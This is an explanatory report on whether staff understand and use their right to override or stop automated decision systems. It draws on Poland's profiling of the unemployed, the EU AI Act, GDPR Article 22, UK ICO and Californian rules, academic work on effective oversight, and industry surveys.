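# Human Oversight of AI Decisions in Practice: Do Staff Understand Their Right to Intervene?

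## What an intervention right is and what must happen for it to work

Human oversight of an automated system is supervision by people who can influence what the system does or what follows from its outputs. Organisations rely on it where a computer's score, ranking or recommendation affects somebody's health, income or liberty. Oversight usually rests on an intervention right, which is a written permission or duty in a law, policy or job description for staff to question the system's output, replace it, or switch the system off. Whether this right protects anyone depends largely on the staff who work with the system every day. They must know they have it, recognise when a case calls for it, and be able to use it in time and without penalty.

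### Poland's profiling of the unemployed, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 the Polish government gave its job centres in almost 350 towns and cities a computer tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups called profiles. The tool was a 24-item questionnaire with a fixed score for each predefined answer, not AI in the present sense. Eight answers came from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. The software then calculated the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness" and assigned a profile.

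The result affected what help people could get. About two thirds fell into the middle profile, which gave them access to the widest range of help. Around 30% fell into the lowest, and most of them were offered no support because the few programmes still open to them ran in very few places.

Counsellors had the right to change the profile that the software proposed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the heads of job centres, which reported that staff had done so in 0.58% of all cases. Because the letter dates from 2015, the figure covers the early period of the scheme and not all five years. *Poland*, written by Jedrzej Niklas for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, puts the early figure more loosely at "just under 1 in 100". The letter also reported a less often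 quoted figure, that 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. For those counsellors, at least, ignorance of the option cannot explain why they used it so seldom.

Lack of time partly explains this. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. According to ministry statistics for December of that year, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor who disagreed with a profile needed more time to type a justification. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that the system records every change of profile, and the ministry could inspect those changes.

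The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reviewed the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and added that counsellors had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The ministry's handbook did give one reason to change a profile, which was that the counsellor sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. That advice might help a counsellor catch a client who was manipulating the interview, but it was little use when the scoring rule misjudged an honest client.

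Counsellors did influence results in ways that never appeared as overrides. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why somebody might find it difficult to take up work, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. One counsellor explained that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client if she thought the only real obstacle was the missing address. Another strategy was to make sure the client ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the same two sociologists, describes staff who were critical of the algorithm, reluctant to override it, and practised at working around it. Such workarounds may help or harm the client, but they leave no record of an objection that could lead anybody to fix the questionnaire.

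### Overriding, challenging and stopping

The Polish counsellors had a right to override the system, which means replacing or disregarding its output in a particular case. Challenging an output, or the system itself, means questioning it formally, for example by escalating it to a manager. A person can have the right to challenge without any power to change the result. Stopping a system means halting its operation so that it produces no further outputs until somebody restarts it.

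The system determines which of these a job requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a factory robot, which may need a stop button or manual controls, with a tool that assesses university applications, where it might be enough for staff to be able to disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts retraining and redesigning a system as interventions. The person who handles ordinary cases can rarely do either.

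A human in the loop reviews the system's output before it takes effect, as the counsellor did. A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs and can step in. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used the term this way at a 2025 research seminar, according to the summary of her talk by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Someone who watches but cannot step in is a mere observer. Sterz and colleagues do not regard this as effective oversight, because an observer cannot prevent harm.

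The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. In Poland, the labour ministry acted roughly as the provider. It issued the tool and the handbook, and it withheld the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. The local job centres were the deployers.

The overseer is the person whom the deploying organisation formally assigns to monitor the system and intervene. The EU's AI Act requires this assignment for high-risk systems. The day-to-day user is the member of staff who works with the outputs in ordinary cases. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan with the tool is a user. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is an overseer, as is a safety officer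 who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. One person can hold both roles, as the Polish counsellor did. Where an organisation separates them, the power to override may lie with someone who never handles ordinary cases, while the doctor or clerk who does can only raise a query.

Much of the research on oversight concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and neglect evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, and the EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for this.

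Front-line staff in the Polish case probably relied too heavily on the algorithm's advice to some extent. The announcement of Sztandar-Sztanderska's seminar at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, *Human in the Loop* (2025), refers to evidence of this. In her fuller study, *How Context Matters* (2025), she nevertheless objects to treating over-reliance as a purely mental failing. She found that policy, the organisation, the staff's professional standing and the technology all shaped what counsellors did. Bias is a poor explanation when a counsellor thinks the profile is wrong but leaves it alone because her manager has forbidden changes.

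### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues ask what has to be true of a person for their oversight to be effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and they can carry out that action, know about both the risk and the action, and want to avert the risk. From this, Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions for effective oversight, each necessary and together sufficient.

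Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default. Such controls are called "pseudo-options". Polish counsellors had causal power both formally and in the software, but lost it wherever a manager prohibited overrides.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The knowledge has to be good enough for the purpose, not perfect. A counsellor who had little training, no guidelines and a profile presented in a way that made it hard to assess would have struggled to meet even that standard.

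They define self-control as the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. This requires a sound state of mind, freedom from certain kinds of pressure, and attention. In their example, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles lacks self-control because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. EDPS calls this condition "agency" and says that operators have it only if they do not fear that the organisation will make them suffer for an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stays closer to the original definition and describes the condition as acting autonomously and retaining attention.

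Staff have fitting intentions when they want to do what their role is for. An organisation can weaken these intentions even in well-meaning staff, as happened in Poland. Job centres with better employment figures received extra money, which managers could pay out as bonuses, so staff had a reason to concentrate on promising clients. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that people in the lowest profile were "a big plus" for her, because she did not have to take care of them and had more time for those she could help. She had little reason to look for people the software had put there by mistake.

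Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, there are limits to what an employer may fairly blame on its staff. A counsellor who had four minutes and was told not to change profiles would not be responsible for a wrong one, even though the rule gave her the final decision.

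This argument is conceptual, not experimental, and the paper acknowledges that someone who began from another purpose, such as accuracy or accountability, might define effectiveness differently. The definitions also rely on the word "sufficient" without settling how many minutes or how much training would be enough. A job centre that wanted to know why its staff changed so few profiles would have to look at what happens in actual cases.

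### From the written rule to the corrected decision

Suppose that the system has produced a wrong output. Before a day-to-day user corrects it, the following has to happen:

1. Somebody has written down a right to intervene that covers the case.
2. The user knows that the right exists and what it permits.
3. The user recognises that this output is one to override.
4. The user can reach and work the control before the output takes effect.
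5. The user feels free to act, and does.

The steps cover the same requirements as the four conditions but separate those that fail for different reasons. Knowing the rule and recognising a case where it applies are both part of epistemic access, yet a counsellor might know the override procedure and still miss a wrong profile. The fourth step requires causal power and enough attention and time to use it. The last depends on staff being free from pressure and wanting to correct the decision.

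Take the written right as given. The chance that the user corrects a wrong output is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(corrected) = P(knows) × P(recognises, if knows) × P(can act, if knows and recognises) × P(dares, if all of these)

Every term refers only to wrong outputs. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

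Suppose, using invented numbers, that users know they have the right to intervene in 80% of cases, recognise the error in 60% of those, are able to act in 90% of the cases that remain, and dare to act in 70% of the cases left after that. Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, 200 go to users who do not know they may intervene, and users who do know miss another 320. In 48 cases users see the error but cannot act in time, and in about 130 they could act but hold back. Only about 302 wrong outputs, or 30%, are corrected, even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time.

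Even if a training campaign taught everybody the rule, the result would rise only to about 0.38. The table shows the effect of perfecting each step alone.

| Step raised to 1.0 (invented figures) | Share of wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Knowing the right (from 0.8) | 0.38 |
| Recognising the case (from 0.6) | 0.50 |
| Being able to act in time (from 0.9) | 0.34 |
| Daring to act (from 0.7) | 0.43 |

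Raising a step to 1 divides the product by that step's old value, so improving the weakest step offers the largest gain. The product can fall well below 1 even when no step is obviously weak. For example, four steps at 0.9 each give about 0.66.

The table assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged, which may be false. People who learn of the right only through a campaign may be worse at spotting errors than colleagues who already knew of it, in which case the gain would fall short of 0.38. A later step can also affect an earlier one. Staff who expect trouble for overriding have less reason to look hard for mistakes, so a change in how managers treat dissent could make them better at recognizing errors as well as more willing to override. Because the steps can affect each other, multiplying a knowledge rate from a survey of nurses by a recognition rate from a laboratory test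 of students does not give a reliable estimate of a hospital's performance.

The Polish figures don't provide the number the formula needs either. The 0.58% is the share of all profiles that counsellors changed, while the formula needs the share of wrong profiles that somebody corrected. Assuming for illustration that one profile in ten was wrong, and that every change corrected a wrong one, counsellors would have caught 5.8% of the errors.

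### What the product leaves out

The formula describes one user and one output. If two reviewers each correct 30% of wrong outputs and their failures are independent, together they correct about 51%. Two counsellors with the same caseload, handbook and manager would tend to fail on the same cases, so together they would correct less than 51%.

A later appeal gives the organisation another chance to find the error. At the seminar, Lauber-Rönsberg listed human re-examination of a contested output as one form of human involvement. Clients in the Polish scheme could not appeal against their profile or see which answers the counsellor had ticked for them, so finding errors depended almost entirely on the counsellor.

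Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers review results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. The formula applies to real-time oversight. It takes the number of wrong outputs as given, whereas repairing the scoring rule would reduce that number, and stopping the system in time would prevent a whole run of errors.

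The measure also ignores correct outputs, so a user who rejected every recommendation, good or bad, would score a perfect 1.0. It gives trivial and grave mistakes equal weight, whereas Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood.

Institutions outside the chain ended profiling in Poland. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres described the tool as useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The overrides gave little indication of this discontent. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court on the more formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and AlgorithmWatch reported that the government tabled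 an amendment to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

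## What laws, policies and supplier documents promise

The Polish counsellors' right to change a profile came from one national scheme. Much broader laws now govern similar work, including the EU's AI Act, data protection law in the EU and the UK, and California's privacy regulations. These laws differ on who may intervene, what that person may do and how much they must understand.

### The EU's AI Act

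Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses of AI in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

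1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

Two of these abilities are the powers to override an output and to stop the system. The others concern the understanding an overseer needs to use those powers well. The list does not include challenging the system.

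Article 14 sets requirements that the provider's product must meet, so a hospital could buy a system with an excellent override control and never tell its staff about it. The hospital's own duties are in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the wording from before the EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms that the competence and training requirements remain.

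Neither article defines "necessary". Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the employer decides how many overseers to appoint and how many cases each handles. The word "authority" may be more useful to staff. If the Act had covered the Polish tool, a manager who banned staff from changing profiles would arguably have taken away the authority that the job centre would have had to give them.

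Under Article 26, the organisation using a system (the deployer) also has a duty to stop it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The article does not specify how a clerk's suspicion should reach the person who can order the suspension.

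The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second reviewer adds little by simply signing off on the first reviewer's decision. But EU or national law may waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

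All of this concerns overseers of high-risk systems. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all staff and contractors who work with AI, whatever the system's level of risk. The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened it. Organisations no longer have to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

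Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the article does not require standardised training, certificates or regular advance checks by the authorities. The agency recommends that organisations record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. Its suggested syllabus runs from the basics of data and AI to role-specific technical, legal or ethical topics, but an employer could teach all of it without telling staff when they may override the system they use.

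The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which include Articles 14 and 26. For stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, it is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until these dates, the weakened Article 4 is the only one of the three provisions that requires employers to do anything about what their staff know.

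### Data protection law and the meaning of "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives its rights to the person a decision affects. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A rejected applicant can therefore demand that somebody look at the refusal, but Article 22 gives no matching right to an employee who has doubts about it.

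Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that this involvement must be more than a token review. If a bank's loan officers approve every score instead of weighing each application, its decisions fall under Article 22, even if their job descriptions give them a larger role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that uses it "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's final signature therefore might not exempt the process from Article 22.

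In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), applied Article 22 to Uber and fined it €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings fell below a threshold. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), no human took part in these decisions, and Uber did not adequately tell drivers that they were automated. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal, considers the fine disproportionate, and says it ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and now has human reviews. The AP penalised Uber for having no reviewer, but a regulator would find it harder to act against a company whose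 reviewers approved everything, because it would first have to prove what the reviewers did.

### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

The UK has relaxed the EU's default rule. Since February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health or ethnicity is involved. The same reform wrote the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" into the definition of a solely automated decision. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed a reading of the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

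- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

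The criteria overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority and good timing give a reviewer causal power, and training gives epistemic access. The draft covers self-control and intentions much less fully. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't protect a reviewer whose changes annoy a manager. A Polish counsellor with a week's training, full formal authority and four minutes per interview might meet most of the criteria on paper.

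The guidance is also unfinished. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The older version stays in place until the new one is published. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

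The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes two terms that readers can confuse. "Human involvement" means a person's part in making the decision, while "human intervention" means a review that the affected person can request after a solely automated decision. If a day-to-day user overrides the system before the decision takes effect, that counts as involvement.

The Dutch AP published its own guidance in July 2025, after a consultation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025), the draft distinguished substantive from symbolic oversight and had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that, under the published version, human assessors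 should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. To meet this demanding standard, a Polish counsellor would have had to weigh a client's homelessness, and would have needed a way to act on it.

California defines human involvement most tightly. Its privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the regulation, involvement requires a reviewer to do all of the following:

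- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The definition thus requires the reviewer to understand the output. If a reviewer has full authority but does not know how to read the score, the business does not legally have human involvement and the duties apply. Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025) explains that these include giving consumers a notice before use that states whether a human will review the output or can override it. However, the definition does not expressly require reviewers to know that they may reject the output.

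### Employers who thought they had human review

Under each of these data protection regimes, employers have an incentive to claim that their staff are meaningfully involved, because the claim takes the decision outside the special rules for automated decisions. Employers can make this claim sincerely and be wrong, as the ICO found when it examined British employers' use of automated tools in recruitment.

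Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers had to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went through to the next stage. But evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. Managers focused on candidates with high scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those lower down. So in the same recruitment round, a successful candidate could have had a proper human decision while an unsuccessful one had none.

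The ICO illustrates this with a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but looks first at the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The manager knows the rule and has the authority to depart from the score, but never opens the red files and so cannot recognise when their scores are wrong.

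Organisations report more oversight when surveys ask them about their own checking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Not all of these systems make decisions about people, so the figures do not directly contradict the recruitment findings. But the employers in the recruitment study would probably also have said that they check outputs, so an organisation's statement that its staff review outputs is weak evidence that they do.

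### What suppliers contribute

The AI Act gives the supplier's documents a large role in oversight. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must identify the oversight measures it needs, and then build them into the system where technically feasible, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions when they use the system. The supplier's manual may therefore be where day-to-day users learn how and when to exercise a general right to override.

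Providers learn how deployers use the system mainly when something goes wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions and to inform the provider of risks and serious incidents. It does not require them to report whether their overseers have understood the instructions.

The ICO had noted in earlier work that many providers of recruitment tools did not design or market their scores as a means of making decisions. Employers used them that way regardless. The ICO now expects developers to review their design and marketing, and suggests that they may need to give customers new advice. Changing the design may have more effect than advice, because a dashboard that sorts candidates from green to red can lead managers to stop reading before they reach the bottom, whatever the manual recommends.

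### The named overseer and the day-to-day user

The laws also differ over whose understanding matters. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, Article 26 of the AI Act would require the hospital's assigned overseer, a senior radiologist, to have competence, training, authority and support. An emergency doctor who reads scans with the tool at night but is not an assigned overseer is covered only by Article 4. The hospital must support his AI literacy, but the Act does not require it to tell him that he may disregard the tool. His professional duties may fill that gap, but a benefits clerk may have no comparable duties.

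British and Californian rules apply their requirements to whoever takes part in the individual decision. In principle, this is better for the day-to-day user, because the person who clicks "reject" must be trained and have authority. But employers can also comply by moving the decision up to someone who already has authority. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say the burden of review in California will likely fall on relatively "high-up" individuals. If an office handles 400 applications a day and only one manager can change outcomes, she has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. That leaves her little time to use her authority, and the staff who know the applicants best can't change the result.

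Official guidance also tends to address people at some distance from the cases. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is written for data protection officers, compliance professionals and technical leads. The consultation draft of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is written for data protection officers, the organisations responsible for the data and others involved. Someone still has to turn these documents into instructions for a hiring manager or a caseworker.

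The texts prescribe little that would reveal whether this has worked.

| Provision | Whose understanding it covers | What they must understand | Check it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Whatever "necessary" competence and training include | None |
| AI Act, Article 4 | All staff and contractors who operate or use AI | AI literacy, at no guaranteed level | None |
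| ICO draft guidance | Whoever reviews the individual decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | A record of how the person was involved |
| California, § 7001(e) | The human reviewer | How to interpret and use the output | None in the definition |

Even the ICO's record covers only what the reviewer did. It might show that a manager opened a file and rejected the candidate, but not whether the manager knew they could decide otherwise. The AI Act comes closest to an indirect check by requiring deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer could use these logs to look for overseers who never intervene, but Article 26 does not require it to.

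The Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that the workers will be subject to it. A warehouse worker whose shifts are assigned by such a system must therefore be told about it. But the supervisor who could correct those assignments gets an explanation of that power only if the employer chooses to include it in the training.

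### Whether an oversight requirement can do harm

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight requirements can leave the public worse off. That would be a more serious problem than the gaps described so far, which seem to be omissions that better drafting could fill. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare.

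According to Green, these policies let a government use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person supervises each one. He argues that people cannot do this reliably, citing what he describes as the vast majority of research. If he is right, requiring supervision removes an objection to using the algorithm but leaves the danger in place. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm with a clear conscience, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who should have caught the error.

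Whether an oversight rule does harm depends largely on what the agency would have done without the tool. In the invented example above, staff corrected about 300 of 1,000 wrong outputs and left 700 standing. If caseworkers without the tool would have made 500 mistakes, a rule that persuaded the agency to adopt it made things worse, but if they would have made 900, the public gained despite the poor oversight. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, and that many of those in use are error-prone and biased. His argument therefore shows that having a reviewer is not a sufficient reason to adopt a tool, but not that every oversight rule does harm.

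Data protection law fits his description well. Under the GDPR, the UK rules and California's regulation, human involvement releases an organisation from the restrictions on automated decisions, and the ICO found employers relying on involvement that did not exist. Regulators are trying to close this loophole by insisting that involvement be meaningful, and the ICO looked beyond job descriptions to what happened in practice. But such inquiries take effort, and most employers will never face one.

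The AI Act is a less clear example. It treats oversight as one of several safeguards, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It also names automation bias, so its drafters knew of Green's main worry. They wrote that the system should enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. This assumes that people who know about automation bias are less prone to it, but the Act does not require anyone to demonstrate this.

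Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, which would neither abandon human oversight nor ban algorithms altogether. First, an agency would have to write a report justifying the use of an algorithm for the decision and giving evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency would have to publish the report, and it could not use the algorithm until the report had passed public review and won approval.

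Article 26 has no equivalent approval stage. It requires public authorities to use only registered high-risk systems, which lets outsiders learn that a system exists, but it does not require evidence that overseers catch errors. Poland's experience offers some support for Green's view that approval should come before use. The audit office and the Constitutional Court objected after job centres had already profiled clients for years, and an approval stage might have brought those objections forward. But it would also delay useful tools, and officials could fill in the forms as mechanically as some reviewers approve scores. Green thinks much of his analysis applies to private employers too, but a company has no obvious counterpart to democratic approval.

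Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a similar complaint in *Humans in the Loop* but give different advice. The three law professors do not agree on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, but they object to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Legislators fall into it when they worry about something an algorithm does badly and add a human, assuming that the two will combine their strengths. However, a person and a machine working together also have problems, including some that neither would have alone.

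"Humans in the Loop" argues that legislators should first decide what the human is for, and it distinguishes nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors and bias, keep the system resilient, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or be accountable for the result. Others serve as stand-ins, as an interface between the system and other people, as friction that slows it down, or as a "warm body". The paper argues that legislators should then regulate the technology, people and organisation together, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

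Crootof and colleagues cited the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The current text does give overseers a purpose: to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The abilities to override and stop the system suit a person whose job is to correct errors and deal with emergencies. Article 22 of the GDPR is vaguer about the purpose of human intervention. When a rejected borrower asks for it, the bank could send the file to somebody who looks for mistakes in the score, or to somebody who listens to the borrower's circumstances and may make an exception. The first reviewer needs technical training and information about past errors, while the second needs time to talk and permission to depart from the bank's usual policy. If a bank gives both tasks to one employee, she may do neither well.

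Specifying the role would give employers something definite to teach, though it would not guarantee good oversight, since even a clearly described task can be impossible to do in 72 seconds. A hiring manager told to "review the score" has to guess what would justify changing it. If the instruction were to look for relevant experience that the tool failed to count, the manager would know where an override might be needed.

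## Whether staff know the right exists, when it applies and how to use it

Before staff can use a right to intervene, they need to know that it exists, when it applies and how to use it. A hiring manager, for example, must know that she may reject the screening tool's score, when she should do so, and which button or form to use or which colleague to contact. Staff can know some of these things but not others. Many Polish counsellors knew that they could change a profile and how to do it, but had little guidance on when. A nurse might know from experience that an alarm goes off too late for frail patients, but not know that she may change the setting.

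Each gap in knowledge needs a different remedy. An employer can tell staff in one sentence that they may override a system. To learn when they should, staff need examples of the system's typical mistakes, and to learn how, they need practice with the actual controls. Staff who know a rule such as "check the score if the applicant trained abroad" may still fail to notice an applicant it applies to.

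### What specialists know about their organisation's procedures

ISACA (2026), an international association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 specialists in these fields about AI at work. It found that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems if things went wrong. Only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's commentary on the poll. The remaining half presumably worked for organisations that had no such process or did not test it regularly.

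The poll also asked how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 56% did not know. ISACA reported in a preview of the results that 32% believed they could do it within an hour and 7% thought they would need longer. Many of the people who gave these estimates may never have tried to halt a system.

The poll's respondents are specialists, so it does not measure what ordinary users know. Clerks may know less than these specialists about emergency shutdowns, which they would rarely order, but more about routine overrides. A clerk who rejects a score every week knows that she can, while a security officer at headquarters may never have seen her screen. The poll is better evidence about the organisations. If the people whose job is to check controls have not heard of an override process, it is less likely that anyone has explained one to the clerks.

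The wording of the questions also limits what the answers can show. One question combined shutting a system down with overriding it, and the other covered only halting a system after a security incident. A respondent could truthfully report having a documented process even if it let the IT department disconnect a system but gave a benefits clerk no way to correct an individual decision.

In the preview, 20% of specialists also did not know how humans routinely oversee AI decisions in their organisation. Another 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% that people intervene only when something alerts them to a possible problem. Staff who approve actions need to know how to refuse one. Those who respond only to alerts also need to know that an output can be wrong even when no alert appears.

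Organisations are doing more to inform their staff than they did a year earlier. The share of respondents whose organisation trains all employees on AI rose from 22% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, and the share with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38%. But the training figure does not measure what the training covers, so a course on writing better prompts would count. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to gaps in training.

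### What managers believe about their staff

The technology publication CIO.com and the consultancy PwC UK asked managers about the staff who use AI. According to PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), 92% of IT leaders were highly confident in their ability to override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident in their workforce's understanding of AI's limitations. An insurance company's chief information officer told the researchers that override mechanisms must be "not just documented, but understood by the people using the systems day to day".

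The gap between 92% and 23% is less striking than it looks, because the first figure counts leaders with "high levels of confidence" and the second only those with complete confidence. The 92% figure also concerns IT leaders' own ability to override AI, which may come from administrator access that a claims handler does not have. The 23% figure is about the workforce's understanding of AI's limitations, which staff need in order to judge when to intervene, but they could have it without knowing whether they may intervene or how.

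PwC does not state how many people took part. It also advises companies on AI and its governance, so it benefits if readers conclude that their oversight needs work. The figures make it plausible that managers see a weakness here, but they cannot show how large it is, because managers may judge the workforce too harshly or too generously.

### What HR professionals say about themselves

A working group of EAPM, the federation of European HR associations, asked 327 European HR professionals in 30 countries about their own knowledge. CIPD (2026), the professional body for HR in Britain, published the results. Most respondents were heads of HR with over 15 years' experience, so they may supervise the people who use hiring software more often than they use it themselves.

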